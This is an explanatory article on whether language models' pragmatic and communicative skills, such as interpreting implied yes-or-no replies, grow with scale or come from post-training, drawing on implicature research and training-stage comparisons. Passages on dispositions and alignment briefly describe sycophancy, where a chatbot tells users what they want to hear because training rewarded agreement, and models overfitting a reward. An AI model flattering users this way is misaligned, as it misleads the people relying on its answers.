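# Which communicative skills of language models improve with scale and which depend on post-training

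## Communicative skills and the stages of training

Communicative skills are the skills, beyond grammar and vocabulary, that people need to understand one another in conversation. For example, if Esther asks her friend Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and he answers, "I have to work," she will take this as a refusal, even though he has not said no or mentioned the party. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) use this exchange to ask whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make the same inference. Developers first train such a model on an enormous body of text, then use far less data to train it to behave as an assistant. Some communicative skills may come from the first stage and improve as models grow, while others may depend on the later training.

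### What a listener has to work out

Esther's inference has several steps, even if she makes it instantly. She asked a yes-or-no question and assumes that Juan is answering it. She knows that people at work on a Friday night cannot be at a party, and she can expect Juan to know it too. His remark is an answer only if he means that he is not coming. After a different question, the same words would convey something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* has an almost identical exchange, and notes that if the question were "What are you going to do today?", the speaker would mean only that she is going to work.

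Linguists call this side of meaning pragmatics, which *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines as "the use of language in context". Semantics deals with what words and sentences mean in themselves. The philosopher Paul Grice coined the word implicature for something a speaker conveys without saying it. The difference between saying and implying also matters for honesty. Juan has lied if he has no work on Friday, but if he does have to work and still plans to come, he has misled Esther without lying.

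Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained implicature by treating conversation as a joint effort. Under his cooperative principle, speakers make the contribution that the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He divided this into four groups of maxims, and illustrated most of them with people who are mending a car or baking a cake:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more. A mechanic who needs four screws expects four from a helper, not two or six.
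- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or have no good evidence for. A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt.
- Relation: be relevant. Someone in the middle of mixing a cake has no use for a good book.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly. A reviewer who writes that a singer produced "a series of sounds" resembling a song, and not that she sang it, implies that she sang it badly.

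People break these maxims constantly, and many implicatures arise because a hearer looks for a reason behind an apparent breach. Suppose a traveller who wants to visit a friend in France asks where the friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." That is too little information to plan a visit, so the traveller will conclude that the speaker does not know the town and could not name one without going beyond the evidence. Irony breaks a maxim more openly. Suppose a man says "X is a fine friend" of someone who has just betrayed his secret to a business rival. His hearers know that he cannot believe it, so they look for a related claim that he could believe, and the most obvious one is the opposite.

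Juan's "no" is a particularised implicature, because it depends on the particular question and on what both friends know. A generalised implicature accompanies a form of words in most settings: "Some athletes smoke" normally conveys that not all of them do. Speakers can cancel either kind without contradicting themselves, as in "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do" or "I have to work, but I'll come afterwards." *Large language models are not zero-shot communicators*, a blog post by Ruis, Khan and colleagues, draws a similar line between context-free and context-heavy cases. "Some", as an answer to "You know all these people?", needs little context, though they add that some linguists would count this case as semantics. "I've gotta get up early", as an answer to the offer of a nightcap, requires some knowledge of drinking and mornings. A program could in principle learn the first from how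 people use one common word, while the second draws on a great deal of knowledge about life.

Grice knew that his scheme was narrow. He framed the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information efficiently, and he left out rules such as "Be polite", though he thought these could produce implicatures too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, some later critics find the maxims too loosely worked out to explain many cases, and others would derive them from more general principles, as relevance theory does.

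Speakers also fit their language to the occasion, even when they imply nothing. A register is the variety of language that suits a situation. A shop may put "We regret that we will close at noon today" on its door, while an employee texts a friend "heads up, shutting at 12".

### Listener skills, speaker skills and dispositions

Ma and colleagues sort the tests in this field by linguistic phenomenon, such as implicature or reference. Tracing a skill to a stage of training requires sorting them by what the model has to do. For example, in an anecdote from the post by Ruis and colleagues, a user asked InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, "Have you seen my phone?" and it answered "Yes, I have seen your phone." A person might have said that it was in the user's bag. The reply alone doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the request behind the question or detected it but still replied poorly.

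A listener skill is the ability to work out or judge what an utterance means in context. These skills include inferring an implied yes or no, explaining why a speaker chose certain words, and recognising irony, sarcasm, metaphor and humour. Researchers can test them by comparing the probabilities a model gives to two readings of a sentence, so the model does not have to write anything.

Speaker skills are those a model needs to write text that suits the situation and the hearer. They include matching a tone, style or register, and convergence, which is a speaker's shift towards the other person's wording or grammar. Politeness and persuasion are also speaker skills, since a tactful or convincing sentence has to suit the hearer.

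A communicative disposition is what a model tends to do when it could give several different replies. For example, a model may be able to write "Which of the two do you mean?" but hardly ever do so. Asking for clarification is therefore a disposition, as are correcting a user's false assumption, expressing doubt, and sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Dispositions and skills overlap, since flattering well takes communicative skill and an honest "I'm not sure" takes some internal estimate of confidence. But a test of a disposition counts how often the model does something, rather than measuring how well it does it, as a test of a skill would.

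### How developers make a chat model

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. Their pretraining text includes web pages, academic papers and code.

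Pretraining does not reward a model for answering a user. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta that has only been pretrained, continues with George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar trivia, much as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been post-trained, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

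Many developers now add a stage called midtraining, which uses the same objective as pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. Olmo 3's midtraining text includes instructions with answers and examples of step-by-step reasoning, which the team added to prepare the model for later stages. Ettinger and colleagues count midtraining as part of making the base model, the model that exists before post-training begins, while Lambert lists it as a post-training technique. The label matters when comparing a base model with its chat version, because a recent base model may already have been trained on many good answers to instructions.

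Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on example prompts with good answers, so it learns to reply to a prompt instead of continuing it. When the prompts are instructions, this stage is also called instruction tuning. About one in seven of the SFT prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct, the family's chat model, comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The team replaced answers from older OpenAI models with answers from the newer GPT-4.1, so Olmo learns part of its manner from GPT-4.1.

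Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between answers. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark which of several answers to a prompt they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts those choices, and then adjust the chat model until its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the pairs themselves, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Lambert stresses that SFT adjusts a model token by token, while preference training compares whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. He warns that the reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and that a model can overfit to it.

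The preferences need not come from people. For many of the Olmo 3 pairs, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. For others, a GPT model judged a set of answers, and the team used the worst as the rejected one. Both methods favoured long answers, a bias the chatbot can learn, so the team kept only chat pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

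The last stage for Olmo 3 is reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks that a program can check. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer gets a reward. In mathematics the reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, and code has to pass a set of tests. Training then makes each answer more or less probable according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. A program cannot check whether a reply is tactful, so for general chat, which supplies about 29 per cent of the prompts at this stage, another language model gives each answer a score between 0 and 1.

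The amounts of data for Olmo 3 Instruct differ enormously between stages:

| Stage | What training makes more probable | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | the actual next token | up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining, then long documents | the actual next token, in selected text | 100 billion tokens, then 50 or 100 billion |
| SFT | the tokens of an example answer | 2,152,112 prompts |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | the preferred answer over the rejected one | 259,922 prompts |
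| Reinforcement learning | answers with above-average reward | 171,950 prompts |

Other developers order the stages differently. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of six open models. For the largest, the team first used reinforcement learning to train five specialists in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, then merged them into one model and applied SFT last. That SFT used 330 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of the 15.1 trillion used in pretraining. Olmo 3's path also differs slightly from the one the table suggests, because the chat model's SFT starts from another Olmo 3 model that has already had SFT on long reasoning. Comparing a model before and after SFT can therefore mean different things in different families.

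Post-training also takes up a growing share of training. The base model for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 took about 47 days to train, and post-training took about 9 more. The team later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on fewer processors. Lambert estimates that post-training made up only about 5 per cent of the computation for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and expects the share to keep rising. Results from a few years ago, when models received less post-training, may not apply to newer models.

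### What scale means

Scale refers to both the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the amount of text used in pretraining. The two do not always rise together. The largest *K2-Horizon* model has 375 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, while four smaller models in the family were pretrained on 22 trillion. Parameter counts also need careful interpretation, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. One of those four models has 36 billion parameters but uses fewer than 5 billion per token, and it performs nearly as well as a conventional model in the family that uses all of its 32 billion.

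A scaling trend is a regular change in some measure as scale grows and everything else stays the same. The four siblings share the same training text and pretraining recipe, so differences between their base models can show the effect of size and design. Saved versions from a single pretraining run can show the effect of training on more text. Comparing two commercial chatbots of different sizes doesn't isolate either effect, because their makers have usually changed the post-training as well.

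The choice of measure can hide a trend. Small models often score no better than chance on hard tasks, so a skill looks absent until it suddenly appears at some larger size. To detect progress earlier, Ettinger and colleagues measure the probability a small model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. This measure can improve while the share of correct answers stays flat.

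### Why the source of a skill could matter

Listener skills might improve with scale because the next line of a novel often depends on whether a character has just refused an invitation, so learning to predict text well probably involves learning some implicature. Dispositions seem to depend more on post-training, since internet text contains people who ask, guess, flatter and contradict, and post-training favours some of these habits over others. Both explanations are guesses until someone compares models of different sizes and at different stages of training. Researchers also dispute whether post-training teaches new abilities or brings out existing ones.

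Whether a skill comes from scale or post-training matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. If persuasion improves with scale alone, each larger model will be more persuasive even if its developers don't want that, so each one should be tested for it. If sycophancy comes from post-training, developers can address it by changing the examples, raters and rewards they chose. A chatbot might also understand exactly what a user means and hopes to hear, but give a bad answer because its training rewarded agreement. Making that model larger would improve its understanding of the user without correcting what its training rewarded.

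## What it means for a skill to depend on a training stage

Suppose a base model correctly interprets 60 per cent of a set of exchanges like Esther and Juan's, and its chat version interprets 85 per cent. Post-training raised the score, but it may not have taught the model anything about implicature. The base model may have learned to work out such replies and still have failed the test, for instance by continuing the prompt with another exam question. A skill can relate to the training stages in at least four ways:

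- Visible after pretraining: the base model already does well on an ordinary test, and later training changes little.
- Hidden until elicited: the model acquired the skill in pretraining, but a plain question does not bring it out. Elicitation means bringing out an ability the model already has, with a prompt or a little training.
- Taught by post-training: the base model lacks the skill, however researchers test it.
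- Weakened by post-training: the base model does better than its chat version.

Two kinds of experiment help to tell these apart. One is few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the question without any training. The other compares matched checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved after each training stage, so that only the stage differs. The size of the base model and the amount of post-training data also provide evidence.

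| Skill | Few-shot prompting of the base model | Matched checkpoints | Larger base models | Post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible after pretraining | adds little to a good score | scores stay level | usually do better | none needed |
| Hidden until elicited | closes most of the gap to the chat model | scores jump early, usually at SFT | need less help to show the skill | a little, even if it does not involve the skill |
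| Taught by post-training | leaves a large gap | scores rise at the stage that trains the skill | still do poorly | a lot, on the skill itself |
| Weakened by post-training | keeps the base model ahead | scores drop at some stage | improve while chat versions lag | a little may restore the skill, if it is only suppressed |

A skill often depends on more than one training stage. A model might learn to recognise Juan's refusal in pretraining and to report it as "no" in SFT. Success after light training doesn't prove that the skill was there before, because a model can learn a simple rule from a few examples.

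### How a bias can look like a lack of understanding

Suppose a test has 50 items whose right answer is "yes" and 50 whose right answer is "no". Log-odds measure the model's preference on each item, and are the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. On half the items in each group, the log-odds favour the right answer by 0.5, which gives that answer a probability of 62 per cent. On the other half, they favour it by 1.5, which gives it a probability of 82 per cent. If the model always gives the more probable answer, it scores 100 per cent.

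Now add a constant bias of 1 towards "yes", perhaps because "yes" is the commoner reply in the pretraining text:

| Right answer | Items | Log-odds of "yes" without bias | With bias | Result with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 25 | +0.5 | +1.5 | right |
| yes | 25 | +1.5 | +2.5 | right |
| no | 25 | −0.5 | +0.5 | wrong |
| no | 25 | −1.5 | −0.5 | right |

The bias of 1 towards "yes" lowers accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent. Every "yes" item still has higher log-odds of "yes" than every "no" item, so moving the cut-off from 0 to 1 would correct all the errors. Training that only removes the bias would also bring accuracy back to 100 per cent, and this 25-point gain could be mistaken for a gain in understanding. A bias of 2 would lower accuracy to 50 per cent, the same as guessing, even though the model would still separate the items perfectly.

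Psychologists deal with this problem through signal detection theory, which measures sensitivity, or how well a judge separates two kinds of item, independently of any bias towards one answer. Laubrock (2026) applied the theory to language models in *Represented but misread*. He calculates sensitivity from the AUC, the probability that a random item of one kind scores higher than a random item of the other. The formula is *d′* = √2 · *z*(AUC), where *z* converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. A *d′* of 0 means chance performance, and a negative value means that the model tends to rank the items the wrong way round. In the example above, the AUC is 1 with or without the bias.

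Laubrock asked models whether sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. The base versions of Olmo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, an open Swiss model, answered "False" almost every time. They were also poor at distinguishing true sentences from false ones, with sensitivity scores of 0.80 and −0.88 on a scale that ended at 4.54. After SFT the scores were 3.36 and 4.54, so SFT did more than remove a bias toward "False". But it probably did not have to teach the models which sentences were true. Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that look for a property in a model's internal activity, and they separated true from false sentences perfectly in both base models.

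The base versions of Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B already answered these questions perfectly, so the same skill can be visible after pretraining in one model family but hidden in another. A probe is only partial evidence of a hidden skill, because it can pick up information that the model never uses.

### How the choice of test can hide a skill

Researchers often test a model by asking it questions, but they can also read its probabilities directly. For example, a model that has learned English subject-verb agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Researchers can compare those two probabilities, or they can ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Asking also requires the model to interpret the question and report its own prediction.

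Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting with direct measurement of a model's probabilities. They tested six models on four tasks, from predicting the last word of a sentence to picking the more grammatical of two sentences. Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. Prompted answers agreed less with the direct measurements as the questions moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that failure on a prompted question is not conclusive evidence that a model hasn't learned a rule.

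Task demands, a term from developmental psychology, are the parts of a test that are hard for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, babies of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, before they can say any words themselves, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that task demands often cause more trouble for small models than for large ones, which distorts comparisons between models of different sizes.

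Hu and Frank gave 13 base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, more and less demanding versions of the same tests. The more demanding version might require the model to write out an answer, while the other compared the probabilities of fixed options. Larger models showed a smaller gap between the two versions on number-pattern puzzles (*p* = 0.009), word prediction (*p* = 0.005) and, less clearly, judgments of grammar (*p* = 0.046). Hu and Frank also tested Olmo 7B on the first two tasks at different points in pretraining, and its abilities appeared earlier on the less demanding version. When a skill seems to grow with scale, part of the improvement may therefore come from models getting better at handling the demands of the test.

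The trend was mostly flat in the Pythia models, which had seen far less text, and was not statistically significant for trick questions. In one of these, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first, and the larger models strongly favoured such intuitive answers.

Scoring can also distort a trend, especially for so-called emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, so the whole answer is right with probability *p*⁵. If larger models raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 0.9, the share of correct answers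 rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent, which looks like a sudden jump, while the average number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed jumps appeared under just two measures, exact match and a right-or-wrong multiple-choice score. Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored some of these tasks for Google's LaMDA models using the probabilities the models gave to the options, and the jumps disappeared.

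Some jumps remain after this kind of rescoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes applying it to versions of models saved during pretraining. On two sets of exam questions, scores still rose sharply only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all.

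A skill can also be partly present. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. The two smallest models always chose "a", and of the five sizes analysed in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" where it was right. Yet the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters already had internal features that represented the word after the article. Multiplying the strength of those features by five made "an" much more likely. The models in the main experiments had been through post-training, so these results link the skill to size but don't show which training stage produced it.

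### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, meaning post-training, only teaches the model which format and style to use with people. The paper called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, and it became influential that year. If it is right, almost everything a chatbot can do is already present in its base model, even if it isn't visible there.

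"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by training a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no preference optimisation. Human judges rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's on 43 per cent of 300 prompts, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, on 65 per cent. None of the 1,000 examples was a conversation with several turns, but the model could still hold one, and training on 30 extra dialogues made it much better at this.

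The result shows that people can like a model's answers after very little post-training. It is weaker evidence about particular skills, because the judges compared whole answers and most of the prompts were single questions. A model could do well on that test without ever asking what a user meant. DaVinci003 and GPT-4 also had different base models from LIMA, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training.

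*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) went further and used no training. Its method, URIAL, puts the same prompt, containing instructions and a few sample exchanges, before every question to a base model. This greatly narrowed the gap between base models and their post-trained versions. The paper also compared the two kinds of model token by token and found that they had the same first choice at most positions. This agreement is weaker evidence of similar dispositions than it seems. If a base model would open its reply with "Yes" and the chat model with "Which", the two may agree on every later token when given the same opening, and still send the user very different replies.

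Critics objected that the hypothesis was vague and that on many tasks scores keep rising well beyond a thousand examples. Lambert was one of them. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, responded with a definition that anyone can test. They ask how much information someone must add to a model to make it reach a given score:

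*C*(*T*δ | θ) = min { length(*P*) : score of *P* on *T*, using θ, ≥ δ }

Here *T* is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights and *P* a program that can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. Under the hypothesis, many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the team searched for short programs and reported the shortest they found.

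Some of the programs were very short. One of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. None of the three pretrained models scored above 29.6 per cent unaided. Half a kilobyte is too little information to teach a model arithmetic and English, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining. The team also mostly used versions saved before midtraining, a stage that often includes instructions with answers.

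Reaching the best scores took much more, about 5 million bits in mathematics and 25 million in instruction following for Olmo 3 7B. After post-training, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. On this evidence, post-training mainly makes existing abilities easier to reach, as the second of the four possibilities predicts. But it also raised the team's best mathematics score with SmolLM3, a smaller model, from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent. That gain could be new ability, or existing ability that the team's search had failed to elicit. The post-training data also included training examples for these same tests.

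The hypothesis may fit some skills better than others. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning may be less superficial than style. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, but they tested no skill that depends on a conversation partner as much as asking for clarification does.

### A case where post-training makes answers worse

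Post-training can damage a skill, which the superficial alignment hypothesis gives little reason to expect. Laubrock found an example when he asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. He compared six base models with their final versions on three collections of text, using the same prompt for both. Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average across model families. For Apertus on textbook summaries, it fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after SFT, and later stages did not restore it. However, many of the base models were already poor at the task, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop under all three prompt wordings he tried.

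The training data may help explain why negation improved and authorship did not. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations in Olmo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether a text was written by a person or an AI.

He then trained the Olmo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts. Sensitivity on new texts of the same kind reached 4.28, compared with 0.13 when the labels were random. It also rose to 2.18 on articles from a local newspaper and 1.39 on textbook summaries. But it fell to −0.58 on short chat messages, where the model now tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI ones.

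The result on chat messages suggests that the model learned which features mark AI writing in news and applied them to chat, where they did not hold. These features were easy to find, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies separated the texts about as well as the probes did, so two thousand examples may have been enough to learn them. A small training set is therefore not enough to show that a model already had a communicative skill, and the skill also needs to be tested on other kinds of conversation.

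### What reinforcement learning adds

Researchers have argued about elicitation most when discussing reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. In 2025 Yue and colleagues measured pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them when both were given enough attempts. This suggested that the training made correct solutions more frequent without extending the range of problems the models could solve.

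Two groups disputed this the same year. Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer and reported that it solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. Wen and colleagues pointed out that a model given many attempts can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models still did better than their starting models.

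A model that rarely succeeds can still score highly if it is given many attempts. If it succeeds 2 per cent of the time, it has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But a user normally sees only one reply, so a rare success matters little for a communicative disposition such as asking for clarification.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, examined what three kinds of post-training changed inside models. They use "grounding" to mean following information in the prompt when it conflicts with what the model has memorised. In research on conversation, the word usually means building shared understanding, for example by asking a question, and their experiments did not test that skill.

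They started nine training runs from one Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Five runs used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning with the same kind of group comparison as Olmo 3's, three used SFT, and one used DPO. For the main test, they showed the model texts that contradicted 1,089 facts it had correctly recalled from memory. Before training, when the model gave one of the two competing answers, it followed the text 55.8 per cent of the time.

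The GRPO runs changed this by less than 4 percentage points, and the two that the researchers repeated showed no reliable gain. SFT on conflicting texts added about 6 points and DPO about 9. On questions like those in its training data, DPO raised the figure from 58.6 to 96.4 per cent. The GRPO training worked, since one run clearly improved the question-answering score used as its reward, but it had little effect on this behaviour, which four of the five rewards did not directly target.

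Even the large gains seemed to rely on parts the model already had. Of the eight attention heads (components that move information between words) that mattered most before training, at least seven stayed in the top eight after SFT or DPO. Before any training, the researchers had also found a direction in the model's internal activity that correlated with following the text. Adding it to the untrained model produced 35 per cent of DPO's gain, and subtracting it from the trained models removed most of their gains.

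This supports the view that training elicited reusable parts the starting model already had. That model had already been through instruction tuning, however, so those parts may have come from pretraining or from that earlier post-training. The runs differed in data and length as well as method, so the results cannot be used to rank GRPO, SFT and DPO in general. Other teams have improved the same behaviour with reinforcement learning by rewarding it directly.

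### Missing models and mixed comparisons

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the base versions of their strongest chat models, so outside researchers cannot see what post-training changed in them. Token probabilities can also be hard to get. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI removed access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Most of the evidence therefore comes from smaller open models, and even these often lack public intermediate versions. In Laubrock's study, Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus had a public checkpoint for each stage, but Gemma 3 and Qwen3 had only a base and a final version, so a change in either could have come from any part of its post-training.

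Many published comparisons also vary model size and training at the same time. The three OpenAI models in Hu and Levy's study differed in size, and one had extra supervised fine-tuning while another had reinforcement learning. Separating the effects of size and training requires testing models of at least two sizes, each before and after the same post-training.

*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) came close to this design by comparing LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions, Alpaca and Vicuna. Increasing model size changed how the models distributed attention over a sentence, while instruction tuning mostly had little effect. Tuning did make attention shift more when an instruction came before the sentence, though the base models already shifted somewhat. But attention is only an indirect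 sign of understanding, and Alpaca and Vicuna were tuned on only 52,000 to 70,000 examples, far fewer than Olmo 3 Instruct.

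## Working out an implied yes or no

The argument over where this skill comes from began with the test that includes Esther and Juan's exchange, which Ruis and colleagues published in 2022 and revised in 2023. They found that base models were only slightly better than chance at telling whether a reply meant yes or no, while some fine-tuned models came much closer to human accuracy. They concluded that pretraining alone had not yet produced pragmatic understanding, and that one kind of fine-tuning was important for it. Several newer base models have since scored above 70 per cent on the same test, so the claim about pretraining no longer holds, but it is harder to say how much fine-tuning still adds.

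### The original test

The test has 600 short exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no. The researchers turned each exchange into two sentences that differ only in their ending, "which means yes" or "which means no". A model is right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. OpenAI did not provide these probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so those models had to write "yes" or "no". The researchers averaged the results over six wordings, three written as natural sentences and three with labels such as "question" and "response".

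People scored 86.2 per cent on average. A perfect score was very unlikely because some replies are ambiguous and some official answers are wrong. On 30 items, at most one of the five people who answered agreed with the official answer, and the researchers judged 18 of those official answers to be mistakes. In one of these 18 items, the question is "Are you busy?", the reply is "I'm drowning in work", and the official answer is "no".

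The researchers sorted the models into four groups by their training after pretraining. Base models had none, and a second group had fine-tuning on conversations. The other two groups had instruction tuning, but with different data. Benchmark-level tuning uses one human-written instruction for all the examples in a dataset. Example-level tuning uses a separate instruction for each example, so the training data are more varied.

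| Group | Model | Correct with no examples (%) | With five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| Conversations | BlenderBot, 2.7 billion | 53.4 | 53.3 |
| Benchmark-level instructions | Flan-T5, 11 billion | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| Example-level instructions | text-davinci-001, size unknown | 72.3 | 74.5 |
| Example-level instructions | GPT-4, size unknown | 81.8 | 82.0 |

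Two later OpenAI models and ChatGPT scored between 70 and 73 per cent without examples. GPT-4 reached 86.5 per cent, matching the human average, when the prompt gave five examples with written reasoning and asked it to reason the same way. In one exchange, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told, "You can't rely on it." GPT-4 had taken this as "no" under all six wordings. With written reasoning, it usually worked out that a bus must exist if it can be unreliable.

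Written reasoning did not help every model. It lowered GPT-3's score from 68.7 to 60.3 per cent, and text-davinci-001's from 74.5 to 67.3.

The averages for the four groups cannot show that example-level instructions caused the difference, because the groups differ in more than their fine-tuning. Flan-T5 is far smaller than GPT-3, and OpenAI has not published exactly how it trained its models. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* that nobody outside the company can tell which models had reinforcement learning from human feedback, or when.

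### One model before and after tuning

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Ruis and colleagues, who tested a 52-billion-parameter base model from the company Cohere and Cohere's instruction-tuned version of it. They say that the tuning is the only difference between the two. Without examples, the tuned model scored less than two points higher than the base model, but after a single example it scored almost ten points higher.

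A model is unlikely to learn how implicature works from one solved exchange. To test how the examples affected the model, the researchers replaced the answers in them with random ones, so a prompt might include "I have to work" marked as a yes.

| Model | No examples (%) | One example (%) | One, random answer (%) | Five examples (%) | Five, random answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere base | 58.5 | 63.0 | 58.3 | 65.1 | 60.5 |
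| Cohere tuned | 60.2 | 72.8 | 72.0 | 75.4 | 73.5 |
| GPT-3 base | 57.7 | 65.7 | 65.4 | 68.7 | 64.7 |
| text-davinci-001 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 73.4 |

Cohere's tuned model improved almost as much when the example had a random answer as when it had a correct one. The model must mainly have learned from the example that the sentence should end in "yes" or "no", which probably corrected a bias towards one of them, like the bias in the earlier worked example. The tuned model could already interpret many of these replies, and its score of 60.2 per cent badly understated this ability.

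The same prompt helped the base model much less. A random answer in the prompt did not change its score, and five correct examples still left it ten points behind the tuned version. If Cohere's tuning had only made an existing skill easier to bring out, a few examples should have closed more of that gap. The tuning may therefore have improved the skill itself, although better prompts or a little training might have brought out more of the skill in the base model.

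The results for the OpenAI models were different. Without examples, text-davinci-001 scored nearly 15 points higher than GPT-3, but with five examples its lead fell to about 6. A prompt with examples could therefore provide most of the apparent benefit of tuning. GPT-3 gained eleven points from the five examples, and it still gained about seven when the answers in those examples were random.

PaLM, a base model from Google, gained even more on an easier version of the test in BIG-Bench, which leaves out the exchanges its makers thought ambiguous. Ruis and colleagues report that PaLM scored 64.4 per cent without examples and 91.7 per cent with two. People in their study scored 92.8 per cent on the items the two tests share. The researchers argue that the easier items overstate PaLM's ability, which is fair, since people scored only 71.9 per cent on the omitted exchanges. But a gain of 27 points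 from two examples is strong evidence that a large base model could already interpret many implicatures in 2022.

### How size and tuning interact

Without examples, size made little difference to GPT-3, whose four versions all scored between 51 and 58 per cent. The scores of OpenAI's four tuned models rose steadily with size, from 56.5 to 72.3 per cent. With five examples, GPT-3 also improved with size, from 55.7 per cent for the smallest version to 68.7 for the largest, so testing it only without examples would have missed the benefit of scale.

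Ruis and colleagues also compared how fast models improved with size when given five examples. Between its two largest versions, GPT-3 gained 0.04 percentage points per billion parameters, while Cohere's tuned model gained 0.15. Extrapolating from these rates, they estimated that GPT-3 would need 642 billion parameters to match people, and Cohere's model 125 billion.

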